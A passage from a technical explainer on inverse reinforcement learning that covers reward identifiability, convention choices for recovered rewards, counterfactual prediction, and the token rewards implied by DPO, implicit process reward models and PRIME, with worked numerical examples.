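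On average, the min-max fit needs about 3.6 times as many episodes as maximum likelihood for the same accuracy in this example. Its computational advantage is that its loss is always convex, so a descent method can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The likelihood loss is convex for deterministic transitions but not in general, which the paper proves using a two-state example with two unknown rewards and a single recorded episode. The loss is 1.29 at the rewards (2, 4) and 1.48 at (−4, 2), but 1.64 at their midpoint, (−1, 3). It is still unknown whether any method is both statistically optimal and fast to compute for random transitions.

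### What the 1/n rate covers

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that when the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the squared error of the min-max fit falls at the rate 1/n, where n is the number of episodes. The error itself therefore falls as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. The divergence between the agent's distribution of episodes and the fitted one also approaches its minimum at the rate 1/n, whereas previous guarantees for the excess loss gave only 1/√n.

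The leading term of the squared error is d*/n, up to constants and a factor for the confidence level. The effective dimension d* equals λd if transitions are deterministic and the model is correct. Random transitions increase it, and in the faulty door example it is 3.65 instead of 1. A matching lower bound shows that no estimator can achieve a better rate in the deterministic case, apart from logarithmic factors. The paper contains no experiments.

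The theorem also applies when the model is wrong. The fit then converges to the reward in the chosen class whose soft-optimal episodes are closest to the agent's. So a fit with tight error bars may still have converged to the wrong reward.

The paper weights errors by the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the min-max loss, so the squared error of an error vector e is eᵀHe. An action's advantage for a feature is the amount by which the action raises that feature's expected future total above the policy's average. The entry of H for a pair of features is 1/λ times the sum over time of the average product of their advantages.

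Suppose the two-room agent starts in L with two decisions, and the features are "begun in R" and "begun in L", with weights w_R and w_L. Then eᵀHe = 0.197 (e_R − e_L)². If the true weights are (1, 0), an estimate of (101, 100) has zero error by this measure, although both weights are off by 100. The directions with zero curvature are exactly those that leave the distribution of episodes unchanged, and they are the same at every value of the weights. The main theorem assumes that no such directions exist. If some do, the weights are first projected onto the remaining directions, and the guarantee applies only to those.

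If transitions are random, skipping the projection can leave the min-max loss without a minimum. In the faulty-door example, use two features: being in R at t = 1 and trying the door at t = 0. Adding c to the weight of the first feature and subtracting c/2 from that of the second doesn't change the policy or J*. But the agent got through the door 37 times in 62 tries, so the recorded total rises by c(0.37 − 0.31) = 0.06c per episode, and the min-max loss falls by the same amount. The fit therefore keeps increasing the reward for being in R and the penalty for trying the door. Weights that keep growing, or that stop at the edge of the allowed range, are a sign of this problem. The likelihood loss stays the same when the weights change in such directions.

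### A least-squares choice for stationary behaviour

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, study a different setting, in which an agent has a stationary policy, a discount factor below 1 and no final step, and is observed in one long run. They first estimate the policy by maximum likelihood, with an optional penalty for complexity, and take λ log π̂ as a provisional reward. They then choose the reward with the smallest average square, weighted by how often each state and action occurs, among those that differ from the provisional reward by stationary shaping. This reward is unique because the discount factor is below 1.

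This choice is an orthogonal projection, which can't lengthen a vector, so errors in the estimated logarithms don't grow when the observer converts them into a reward. For a policy class that has a fixed number of parameters and contains the true policy, the squared error falls roughly as τ/N, where N is the number of steps and τ is the mixing time, the time the process takes to become nearly independent of its starting point. Rare actions affect the bound only through logarithmic factors, because the error for each action is weighted by how often the agent takes it.

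Belomestny and colleagues state that the method selects a representative reward and does not remove the ambiguity. In the two-room example, suppose that the agent never stops, discounts with a factor close to 1, and earns 1 for each step it begins in R. It then goes to R with probability of about 0.731 at every step. Apart from a constant, the least-squares reward gives 0.5 for beginning a step in R and 0.5 for going there, and it splits the credit evenly like this whatever the agent's reward was.

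The projection would also work for time-indexed rewards, with the visit frequencies at each step as weights. The guarantees about sampling error rely on a single long run, so they would need a new proof for episodes.

### Misjudging the horizon

Suppose that the two-room agent makes two decisions, but the analyst believes that the agent planned for ten and that the recordings stopped early. The analyst fits one weight, for steps begun in R, by maximum likelihood. With ten decisions planned, the model predicts the same probability of going to R at the first two steps, so the best fit is 0.616 at both, and the weight is 0.47. Assuming a distant end thus reproduces the pooling error, even though the analyst kept track of time. Comparing the predictions with the observed frequencies at each step, 0.731 and 0.5, reveals the mismatch, but averaging over steps would hide it.

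The analyst can infer the horizon from the data here only because they restricted the reward to a single feature. If the reward may depend on the action, stationary shaping can account for any value the agent places on what happens after the recording ends. A model whose horizon ends with the recording then fits at least as well as one that ends at any later time, so the analyst can't conclude from the likelihood that the agent planned further ahead.

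Episodes of different lengths raise a related problem. If half the episodes have two decisions, half have three, and the agent knows which it is in, the choices at t = 1 come from two different probabilities, 0.5 and 0.731. Aligning the episodes by the number of decisions left removes this mixture if the reward is constant in time. The analyst can check the alignment by comparing choice frequencies between short and long episodes at the same number of decisions left.

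### Assuming the wrong temperature

When g = 0, assuming the wrong temperature only rescales the recovered reward, but this is no longer true when the terminal reward is known and nonzero. Suppose the two-room agent earns 1 for ending in R and its true temperature is 1. At the last decision, the log-odds of going to R are 1, which the terminal reward fully explains. An analyst who assumes λ = 2 infers that going to R is worth 2. Since the terminal reward accounts for only 1, the analyst wrongly attributes the other 1 to a running reward for heading to R at that step.

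If the observer subtracts a known terminal reward and finds an unexpected preference between actions at the last decision, the assumed temperature λ may be wrong. Adding a known bonus to the reward can show whether it is, because the agent's response reveals λ.

### Choices that nobody announces

Fitting software returns one reward even when the data allow many, and often a penalty on large weights determines which one. In the example with weights w_R and w_L, the data determine only that w_R − w_L = 1, and a small penalty on the sum of squares gives approximately (0.5, −0.5). The negative w_L comes from the penalty, so it is not evidence that the agent dislikes being in L. Weakening the penalty brings the difference closer to 1 but leaves the sum at zero.

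Without the penalty, the estimated weights depend on the starting point. Gradient descent on this problem never changes the sum of the weights, so it ends at (0.5, −0.5) if it starts from (0, 0) and at (3.5, 2.5) if it starts from (3, 3). Refitting from several starting points shows which parts of the estimate came from the data.

The form assumed for the reward can also determine which reward is recovered. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, on any sample, fitting a policy by maximum likelihood is the same problem as min-max fitting over the myopic rewards λ log p for the policies p in the class. An analyst who trains a model to predict actions and reports its log-probabilities as rewards has therefore assumed a myopic agent.

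Many methods give each path a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, and Cao and colleagues suspect that these methods make the same tacit assumption. This criticism is too strong for deterministic episodes of fixed length. The two-room agent plans ahead under its original reward, and its paths from L follow this formula exactly. The formula constrains only the total reward of each path, so whether the fitted reward is myopic depends on the features and penalties, which determine how each total is divided among the steps.

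## Choosing one reward and predicting behaviour under changed conditions

An analyst who can't run further experiments has to pick one reward from the equivalence class to report. The choice can greatly affect predictions of what the agent will do when the environment, the horizon or the rewards change.

### Setting one action's reward to zero

Economists usually choose a reference action a0, such as doing nothing, and set its reward to zero in every state at every time. Putting r_t(s, a0) = 0 into the inversion formula and solving for the soft value gives

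V_t(s) = −λ log π_t(a0 | s) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a0) V_{t+1}(s′), with V_T = g.

One backward pass computes all the soft values, and the inversion formula then gives the rewards of the other actions:

r_t(s, a) = λ log [π_t(a | s) / π_t(a0 | s)] + γ Σ_{s′} [P(s′ | s, a0) − P(s′ | s, a)] V_{t+1}(s′).

In the two-room example with "stay" as the reference action, both rooms have a soft value of 0.693 at t = 1, so the second term vanishes at t = 0. The reward for moving at t = 0 is therefore equal to the log-odds, which are 1 from L and −1 from R. At t = 1, the reward for moving is 0 from either room.

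The agent with the original reward earns 1 for each step begun in R, including at t = 1. The reference rule instead assigns the reward for that later step to the moment of the move, so its numbers can be misread as describing an agent that enjoys moving to R but doesn't care about being there. In general, the rule assigns action a the expected total running reward from taking a now and the reference action at every later step, minus the expected total from taking the reference action throughout. With three decisions, moving from L earns 2 at t = 0, 1 at t = 1 and 0 at t = 2, which is 1 for each remaining step in R.

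The recovered number is the agent's actual difference in value between two plans, but treating it as the reward for a single step is a convention unless the reference action really earns zero. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, proved two corresponding results for a model with two periods. First, the payoffs of the other actions are unique once the analyst fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the random shocks, and the current and future payoffs of the reference action. Second, without any assumption about the reference action's future payoffs, the data still determine how much better it is to take action i now and the reference action next period than to take the reference action both times. In the two rooms, starting from L, "move, then stay" beats "stay, then stay" by 1 under every reward in the class.

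Arcidiacono and Miller (2013), in a draft of *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models off Short Panels*, show that over a finite horizon the analyst may choose a different reference action for each state and period and set its payoff to any number. Each such choice gives rewards that fit the policy exactly.

### Fixing an average reward instead

Some problems have no natural "do nothing" action, or the agent rarely takes it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), by van der Laan and colleagues, generalises the rule. The analyst picks weights μ(a | s) that sum to one in each state and fixes the weighted average reward there at a chosen value c(s). Putting all the weight on one action and setting c = 0 gives the reference rule. The paper treats processes that never end, but over a finite horizon the same algebra gives another backward pass:

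V_t(s) = c_t(s) + Σ_a μ_t(a | s) [−λ log π_t(a | s) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V_{t+1}(s′)].

With equal weights and c = 0, the two-room agent earns 0.5 at t = 0 for going to R and −0.5 for going to L, and nothing at t = 1. This choice is a convention, like the reference rule, but the weights also let the analyst use evidence. Suppose someone has recorded the rewards the agent received in each state at each time, but not its actions. Setting μ to the agent's own policy and c to the recorded averages (0 in L and 1 in R, at both steps) gives V_1 = 0.693 in L and 1.693 in R, and the pass recovers the original reward exactly.

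The paper tests this idea with 20 actions and 2,500 recorded trajectories, plus a separate sample of states and outcomes. With 5,000 trajectories in the separate sample, the mean squared error of the recovered reward was 0.210, compared with 0.443 when the same method used a reference action and ignored the outcomes. With 100 trajectories in that sample, the two versions did equally well.

Spreading the estimation over all actions also helps when the reference action is rare. An earlier neural-network method, DeepPQR, learns the soft value only from the occasions when the agent took the reference action. As the number of actions rose from 5 to 40, these occasions fell from about 6,400 to 800, and DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while the new method's stayed below 0.5. The reference action did earn zero in these simulations, so they don't test how well the methods estimate the reward when that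 convention is wrong.

Comparing two policies doesn't require a convention for choosing the reward if P, γ and the horizon stay the same. Any reward in the class gives the correct difference in value between them, because a potential term adds the same amount to every policy's total. The paper proves the infinite-horizon version. In the two rooms, under the original reward, always moving from L is worth 1 more than always staying. Under the myopic reward, the totals are −1.006 and −2.006, so the difference is still 1.

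### Comparing two recovered rewards

Two analysts who pick different rewards from the class will report different tables of numbers, and subtracting one table from the other can be a very misleading way to compare them. In the two rooms, the reward that favours L at the last decision gives the same policy as the original, while a reward of 2 for each step begun in R does not. Yet subtraction makes the second reward look closer to the original, as the middle column below shows.

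| Reward compared with the original | Root-mean-square difference in the raw tables | Difference after removing potentials |
|---|---|---|
| Favours L at the last decision | 1.118 | 0 |
| 2 for each step begun in R | 0.707 | 0.354 |

To remove the potentials, the analyst converts both rewards to the same convention before subtracting. With equal weights on the actions, let W_t(s) be the expected total reward from choosing uniformly at random from time t onwards, with W_T = 0. Then replace r_t(s, a) with

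r_t(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) W_{t+1}(s′) − W_t(s).

Adding a potential term to r raises W_t by φ_t. This shift cancels, so all members of the class have the same table. If the terminal reward is unknown, starting from W_T = g instead of zero also removes the ambiguity in g.

Distances between rewards, such as EPIC and STARC, are designed mainly for rewards that don't depend on time. They ignore stationary shaping but not time-indexed potentials, so two rewards that are equivalent for a soft-optimal agent with a deadline can appear to differ. They also ignore multiplication by a positive number, although scale matters if the temperature is known. For example, rewards of 1 and 5 for R would be at distance zero but lead to different policies.

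Treating time as part of the state fixes the first problem if the potential is zero after the last decision. Otherwise a real preference between final states could count as shaping, and the distance would leave it out. Omitting the rescaling step fixes the second problem, but an analyst who doesn't know the temperature should keep that step if g = 0, because the policy then doesn't determine the reward's scale.

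A distance of zero applies only to the transition law, discount factor and horizon used in the calculation.

### When a move may fail

Suppose the door from L to R jams at t = 0, so a move succeeds only half the time, and the agent knows this. Under the original reward, staying is worth 0.693 and moving is worth the average of 1.693 and 0.693, or 1.193. The log-odds of moving are 0.5, so the agent moves with probability 0.622.

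The reward from the reference rule gives 1 for moving from L at t = 0. If the agent earns this for trying the door, the log-odds are still 1 and the predicted probability is 0.731. At most one of these predictions can be right.

The predictions differ because the rewards divide the old log-odds of 1 differently between immediate reward and future value. Let Δ = V_1(R) − V_1(L). With the working door, the difference in immediate reward between moving and staying plus Δ equals 1. The jam halves Δ's contribution, so the new log-odds are 1 − Δ/2. The old policy does not constrain Δ, so without further assumptions the new probability of moving could be anything strictly between 0 and 1.

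| Reward | Δ | Prediction if it pays for the action | Prediction if it pays for the actual next room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1 for each step begun in R | 1 | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| Reference rule, zero for staying | 0 | 0.731 | 0.622 |
| Arrivals in R, less 1 for ending there | 0 | 0.731 | 0.622 |
| Favours L at the last decision | −1 | 0.818 | 0.622 |

The last column is the same for every reward. A potential term that depends on the room the agent reaches, φ_t(s) − γφ_{t+1}(s′), telescopes under any transition law. The arrival reward, which came from applying a stationary potential to the original, therefore predicts correctly if an agent that gets stuck in L doesn't collect it. A table r_t(s, a) doesn't show whether the reward depends on the room reached, because its entries are averages under the old law.

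Attaching the reward to outcomes is sometimes wrong. An agent that likes trying the door itself, and would be as happy with a jammed one, moves with probability 0.731. The analyst can't tell from the old behaviour whether the agent values actions or outcomes, and so has to decide. If several actions lead to the same next states with different probabilities, the table also doesn't determine how to split each entry among those states. In the grid experiments described earlier, this missing information came from assuming that two features generated the reward.

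### Longer episodes and new terminal rewards

A time-varying reward recovered from two decisions doesn't specify the reward for a third, so the analyst has to choose one. Each row of the table below extends a reward that fits the two-decision policy to a three-decision episode, except the last row, which extends only part of such a reward. The entries are the predicted probabilities of going to R.

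| Extended reward | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each step begun in R (the true reward) | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.5 |
| Reference rule, with its last step repeated | 0.731 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reference rule, with its first step repeated | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.5 |
| Arrivals in R, with the penalty for ending there moved to the new end | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.5 |
| Arrivals in R, without the penalty | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |

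In the third row, the agent is indifferent at t = 0 even though moving to R earns a reward of 1, because it can stay in L and collect the same reward one step later. The correct extension would give a reward of 2 for moving at t = 0, since the agent would then have two later steps in R.

An analyst who expects the horizon to change should look for a reward that is constant in time before applying any convention, because the reference rule usually produces a time-varying table even when the true reward is constant in time. If such a reward exists and the rank test shows that it is unique up to a constant, it extends to any horizon without further choices, provided that the agent's reward was constant in time and the terminal reward stays the same.

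Changing the terminal reward is safer, unless the change replaces a terminal reward the analyst never knew. Adding a known amount is the known bonus of an earlier section, and every reward in the class predicts the same reaction. Suppose instead that the agent is told the final room no longer counts, so the terminal reward becomes zero. The original reward already had a terminal reward of zero, so it still predicts an even choice at the last decision. The arrival reward loses its penalty for ending in R, so it predicts that the agent chooses R with probability 0.731. If the agent had been told it would receive an extra 1 for ending in R, both rewards would have predicted 0.731.

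### Which predictions survive the ambiguity

In all these cases, a prediction is the same for every reward in the class if the change turns every potential term into another potential term. The table below applies this rule to a finite horizon with a known terminal reward. The last column is about the change in the agent's soft value, which economists use to measure how much a policy helps or hurts people.

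| Change | Behaviour the same for the whole class? | Change in soft value the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Add known amounts to the rewards | Yes | Yes |
| Remove an action | Yes | Yes |
| Change the temperature by a known factor | Yes | Yes |
| Multiply all rewards, including g, by the same number | Yes | No |
| Multiply the rewards of one action | No, in general | No, in general |
| New transition law or discount factor | No, in general | No, in general |
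| Shorter horizon | No, in general | No, in general |

The second row follows from the first, because removing an action is the limit of an ever larger known penalty on it. The fourth row shows that an analyst can predict an agent's behaviour without knowing whether the agent will be better off. If all rewards in the two rooms double, the agent goes to R at t = 0 with probability 0.881 under every reward in the class. An agent starting in R, however, gains 1.814 under the original reward and loses 0.186 under the reference rule.

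Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, derive the corresponding results for infinite-horizon processes. They treat the reference action's payoffs as free and ask whether the predicted choice probabilities vary with them. The answer depends only on the transition laws, the discount factors and the proposed change, so a researcher can check it before estimating any payoffs. They credit Aguirregabiria (2010) with the finite-horizon result for adding known amounts to payoffs when there are two actions.

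They also cover several cases that the table leaves out. Adding a new action gives a determinate prediction only if its payoff is a weighted combination of existing payoffs and its transitions match. If the weights are fixed and sum to one, the new action's transition law must be the same combination of the existing transition laws. With two actions, giving one group of people another group's payoffs for both actions gives a determinate prediction if the groups face the same transitions, but doing so for only one action never does.

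In Rust's bus problem, we can predict the effect of raising the cost of a new engine by a fixed sum, but not the effect of raising it by 10%, because the original cost is undetermined. Rust avoided this problem by assuming that the replacement cost doesn't depend on mileage and that a new engine costs nothing to run.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues show how far such assumptions can mislead, using a simulated market that firms can enter and leave. To recover the payoffs, a researcher has to fix the entry cost, the operating cost or the scrap value on leaving, and usually sets one of them to zero. Setting the operating cost to zero makes staying in the market look very profitable. To explain why firms don't all enter and stay, the model must then overestimate the entry cost and scrap value. As a result, it overstates the size of a subsidy that covers a percentage of the entry cost, and exaggerates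 how often firms would enter and leave. Setting the scrap value to zero instead makes the estimated entry cost too low, or even negative, and the model may predict a response to the subsidy in the wrong direction.

Their study of American farmland uses real data to test an earlier model of whether owners plant crops, which had set some of the costs of switching land use to zero. The researchers used resale prices of land as a separate measure of the soft value and rejected those zeros. The corrected and original models predict the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but opposite responses to an increase in the cost of replanting, which resembles a fertiliser tax. The rejection depends on further assumptions about how land prices reflect owners' values, but the theory predicts both the agreement and the disagreement between the models.

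With two or more decisions, all rewards in the class give the same behaviour under a new transition law only if, for every function f, the sum Σ_{s′} [γP(s′ | s, a) − γ̃P̃(s′ | s, a)] f(s′) is the same for every action in each state. Learning the reward from a second law requires the opposite extreme, where only constant functions meet this condition. The old policy therefore doesn't determine behaviour under the laws that would reveal most about the reward.

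Assumptions about the form of the payoffs can relax this. Suppose each payoff is the sum of an unknown part that doesn't depend on market conditions and a known measure of revenue multiplied by an unknown coefficient. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that if the market varies enough to determine the coefficients, the data also determine how firms would respond to a more volatile market, even though the unknown part remains ambiguous. As they point out, most published predictions of this kind assume such a form, so they are reliable only if that assumption is correct.

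### Records that end before the agent's horizon

When recordings stop early, the continuation value is unknown and plays the role of g. Arcidiacono and Miller (2020), in the published version of *Identifying dynamic discrete choice models off short panels*, show that the data still determine how people would respond to a temporary change in payoffs, although they don't determine the payoffs. If a known bonus ends before the recording does, the continuation value is the same with and without it, so the backward recursion for the correction starts from zero at the end of the data. A permanent bonus also changes the continuation value, usually by an amount that depends on unrecorded choices.

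They find that the data generally don't determine responses to a new transition law. Determining them requires a condition on payoffs and a version of finite dependence, which means that some path of later choices can erase the effect of a current choice within a few periods. For example, replacing a bus engine resets its mileage no matter how long the replacement was delayed.

### Reporting a range instead of one reward

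When rewards in the class give different predictions, the analyst can report every predicted value. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues develop this approach for dynamic choice models in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*. They derive the tightest possible bounds on quantities such as the average welfare effect of a policy, and provide methods to account for sampling error.

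The jammed door example shows that a weak assumption can be enough to bound the prediction. Suppose the analyst assumes only that the reward at each step depends on the state and action and lies between 0 and 1. The agent chooses evenly at t = 1, so both actions in a room earn the same reward at that step, and Δ is the difference between two numbers in that range, so it can't exceed 1. It can't be negative either, because the difference in immediate reward at t = 0 is 1 − Δ, which also can't exceed 1. The log-odds 1 − Δ/2 therefore lie between 0.5 and 1, and the probability of moving lies between 0.622 and 0.731. The original reward gives the lower end of each range, and the reference rule gives the upper end.

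## Token rewards implied by a tuned language model

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so we can treat each response as an episode. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes writing a response as an undiscounted decision process. The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt x and the tokens so far. The action is the next token, which is added to the prefix to form the next state. An end-of-text token leads to an absorbing state with zero reward, so the model controls the length of the episode.

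Developers often tune such a model from a reference model π_ref and penalise it for departing from the reference. The tuned model π then maximises

E[ Σ_t ( r(s_t, a_t) − β log [π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)] ) ],

where β is the temperature, written λ in earlier formulas. Splitting the logarithm gives the usual entropy bonus plus a known reward of β log π_ref for each token. The earlier results therefore hold with r + β log π_ref in place of r. If s′ is the prefix after adding token a, the soft value is

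V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a | s) exp([r(s, a) + V(s′)]/β),

and the identity between policy and value becomes

β log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

V is zero once the response has ended. When we add up this equation over all the tokens of a response y, the intermediate values cancel, which leaves

Σ_t β log [π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)] = R(x, y) − V(x).

R(x, y) is the total reward of response y to prompt x. V(x) is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(R(x, y)/β) over the reference model's responses to x, so it doesn't depend on y.

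### Two tokens and two steps

Suppose there are two tokens, a and b, and every response is two tokens long. The reference model picks each token with probability 0.5, β = 1, and the only reward is 1, given at the end of the response "aa". The soft value is log(0.25e + 0.75) = 0.357 at the prompt, log(0.5e + 0.5) = 0.620 after a first token a, and 0 after a first token b.

The table shows the true reward, the log-ratio β log(π/π_ref), and a third reward that gives the same policy.

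| Prefix | Next token | True reward | Log-ratio | Reward for starting with a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | a | 0 | 0.263 | 1 |
| none | b | 0 | −0.357 | 0 |
| a | a | 1 | 0.380 | 0 |
| a | b | 0 | −0.620 | −1 |
| b | a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The log-ratios of "aa" are 0.263 and 0.380, which sum to 0.643, or 1 − 0.357. For each of the other three responses, the log-ratios sum to −0.357. The first a has a positive log-ratio, although its reward is zero, because it raises the soft value from 0.357 to 0.620.

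By the equivalence theorem, the tuned model determines the token rewards only up to a potential, which can take any value at each unfinished prefix but must be zero once the response is complete. This example has three unfinished prefixes, so the six token rewards have three degrees of freedom. The log-ratio is the myopic reward among these equivalent rewards, measured relative to the reference model.

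### Prefixes never recur

Assuming that the reward is constant in time helped earlier because the agent could be in the same state with different numbers of decisions left. Here the state is a prefix, and its length gives the time, so any reward on prefixes is already constant in time and the assumption rules out nothing. The existence test also passes for any model that gives positive probability to the same tokens as the reference, because every such model is soft-optimal for some token reward.

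The number of free values is very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each prompt has 2.5 billion two-token prefixes.

Under the much stronger assumption that the reward comes only with the end-of-text token, the policy does determine the reward of every response, up to one constant per prompt. The potential then can't change from one unfinished prefix to the next, because any change would create a reward in the middle of the response. This assumption holds by design when developers tune a model with a reward model that scores only finished responses. Every token except the last then has a true reward of zero, whatever its log-ratio.

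### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, uses the log-ratio identity to tune a model without a separate reward model. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labelled with the preferred one. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people prefer y to y′ with probability σ(R(x, y) − R(x, y′)), where σ is the logistic function. V(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the reward difference, which equals the difference in summed log-ratios. DPO adjusts π to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. In the example, people would prefer "aa" to "ab" with probability σ(1) = 0.731.

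The original derivation treated the whole response as a single action. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derived the same loss with each token as a separate action. They also proved that the log-ratio can replace any token reward, because it gives the same optimal policy and the same preferences between responses.

The theorem requires the soft value to be zero at the end of a response, but the paper's definition of equivalent rewards omits this condition. Under that definition, two rewards are equivalent if they differ by Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for some potential Φ. Every prefix has only one predecessor, so we can construct such a Φ for any two rewards by summing their differences along each prefix. Without the end condition, a reward for "aa" and a reward for "bb" would be equivalent.

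The theorem shows that DPO can represent the preferences that any token reward produces, but not that it recovers the token reward. People who care only about the finished response would produce the same comparisons as people who like a as the first token and dislike b after it, as in the last column of the table. DPO infers each response's total reward from the comparisons, and the reference model determines how that total is divided among the tokens.

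Rafailov and colleagues checked whether a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had tuned to summarise Reddit posts assigned credit sensibly. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changed the salary to 250k and the job to a management position, and found that the altered words stood out in the log-ratios. They found the same for "busted knee" and "iPhone" in other summaries. The log-ratio should fall at such words if the model has learned that a summary with an error is worth less. But they tested only a few hand-made errors, and they call for a larger study. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) displays the token rewards for another pair of responses and concludes that DPO is limited in giving precise token-level preferences.

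Rafailov and colleagues also explain why the log-ratios of preferred responses often fall during training. Averaged over the reference model's own choices, the log-ratio at any prefix is −β times a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it can't be positive. In the example, the average is −0.047 for the first token and −0.120 after an a. Developers often train the reference model on the preferred responses first, so those responses lose probability on average. A negative log-ratio therefore doesn't show that a token made the response worse.

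### Scoring reasoning step by step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, such as a line of algebra, instead of only the final answer. Training one usually requires a label for every step. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) instead trained the log-ratio on labels for whole solutions, then scored each step by its log-ratio.

They justify this with an identity. Let R_θ(y) be the summed log-ratio of a complete response. The summed log-ratio of a prefix then equals

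β log E[exp(R_θ(y)/β)],

where the average is over the ways the reference model might finish the response. In the example, after a first a, the two endings have scores of 0.643 and −0.357. The prefix's score is 0.263, which lies between their ordinary average of 0.143 and their maximum of 0.643, as the paper proves in general. Yuan and colleagues call the score an exact expectation of the outcome reward, but it is an exponential average, which gives good endings extra weight.

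The identity follows from the rules of probability, so it holds for any two language models, including untrained ones. It guarantees that the step scores are consistent with the score of the whole response, but experiments are needed to show whether either is accurate.

Yuan and colleagues trained on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. They then had three language models write 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each test problem and picked the solution whose lowest step score was highest. The table shows accuracy averaged over the nine combinations of model and number of solutions.

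| Method of choosing a solution | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One solution, no choice | 39.1% |
| Log-probabilities of the untuned reference model | 45.8% |
| Step labels from sampled continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 47.8% |
| Best of six ready-made reward models | 49.1% |
| Log-ratio trained with DPO | 50.4% |

The version of the log-ratio method that needed the least computation averaged 48.4%. Math-Shepherd, which Yuan and colleagues reimplemented on the same data, needed about 39 times as much. Further training the DPO version on Math-Shepherd's step labels left its average almost unchanged, at 50.1%. These results are good evidence that the log-ratio method can choose between solutions with little computation, although the untuned model already provided about 60% of the gain over a single solution.

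It is weaker evidence that the scores of individual steps are right, because removing the reference model from the scoring changed the credit of every token but made little difference to accuracy. Choosing by the worst step can also give a different answer from choosing by total reward. Suppose "ba" earned 1, "aa" and "ab" 0.5, and "bb" −5. The log-ratio for starting with b is −0.100 because b can lead to "bb", so the rule would pick "aa", whose worst step is 0, over "ba", which earns more.

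When used to solve problems directly, the reference model got 45.2% right and the DPO-trained scorer only 25.8%. By the log-ratio identity, exp(R_θ/β) is the factor by which tuning changed a response's probability. If both accuracies came from sampling at the models' own probabilities, this factor averaged 0.57 over the reference model's correct solutions and 1.35 over its incorrect ones. In that case, the scorer must have given high scores to some kinds of wrong solution, even though it ranked other models' solutions well.

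### Token rewards in reinforcement learning

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2025) introduces PRIME, which uses these scores to train a model on mathematics and programming problems. A checker gives each response an outcome reward r_o, such as 1 for a correct answer. The token rewards are r_φ = β log(π_φ/π_ref), where β = 0.05 and π_φ is a second language model that starts as a copy of the first. After each batch, PRIME updates π_φ to predict r_o.

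The 7-billion-parameter model initially averaged 28.8% on seven benchmarks. After 240 training steps, it averaged 41.0% with PRIME and 36.9% with outcome rewards alone. With PRIME, it reached 43.9% after 592 steps. PRIME took 40% as many steps as outcome rewards alone to reach the same training reward, but each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, so it was about twice as fast overall.

The telescoping sum suggests that the gain comes from adding a single score for the whole response to the checker's reward, rather than from finer-grained feedback. Let v_φ be the summed log-ratio of a prefix and R_φ that of the whole response. Without discounting, the token rewards from token t to the end add up to R_φ(y) − v_φ(y_{<t}), where y_{<t} stands for the tokens before t. The second term depends only on earlier tokens, so in a plain policy-gradient update it can reduce noise but has no effect on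 average. The lasting effect is to add R_φ(y) to the checker's reward. R_φ(y) is the term left over from shaping with a potential that isn't zero at the end.

One of PRIME's experiments supports this reading. Cui and colleagues compared using v_φ only as a baseline, r_o(y) − v_φ(y_{<t}), with using the token rewards, r_o(y) + R_φ(y) − v_φ(y_{<t}). The second did much better, and the two differ only by R_φ(y), which is the same for every token in the response. The split into tokens may still help by reducing noise, since v_φ is a natural baseline for R_φ. None of the four variants compared added R_φ without v_φ, so the experiment doesn't test whether it does.

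PRIME's main formula also subtracts an average score from every token reward before adding them up, so the total subtracted grows with the number of tokens left to write. As in other episodes that can end early, this constant affects when the model stops, and a positive average favours shorter responses. The strength of this effect depends on the size of the average.

Updating π_φ during training also mattered. When Cui and colleagues instead trained it beforehand on 500,000 extra examples and then froze it, its accuracy at telling correct from incorrect responses started high but fell as the policy changed. Updating it avoids this decline, but the added reward then changes during training. *Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes using predicted response length as a shaping potential, warns that the guarantee that shaping leaves the objective unchanged no longer applies directly if the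 potential is updated along with the policy.

### Conversations and tools

The log-ratio identity relies on deterministic transitions. When a user replies or a tool returns a result, the next state is partly random, and the summed log-ratio equals R − V(x) minus the luck term from the section on estimation. Suppose a user answers yes or no at random, regardless of what the model writes, and yes earns 1. The log-ratio of every message is zero, although the total reward is sometimes 1 and sometimes 0. Training with DPO on such conversations would treat luck as a difference in message quality.

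*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) shows that its training objective for agents is a Bradley–Terry model with one reward per step. But it defines those rewards as log-ratios, and in a random environment some rewards can't take that form, as the yes-or-no example shows. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) uses token log-ratios only as evidence when assigning a reward to each turn of conversation, on the grounds that token-level scores often have high variance and overfit.

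### Reading credit from single tokens

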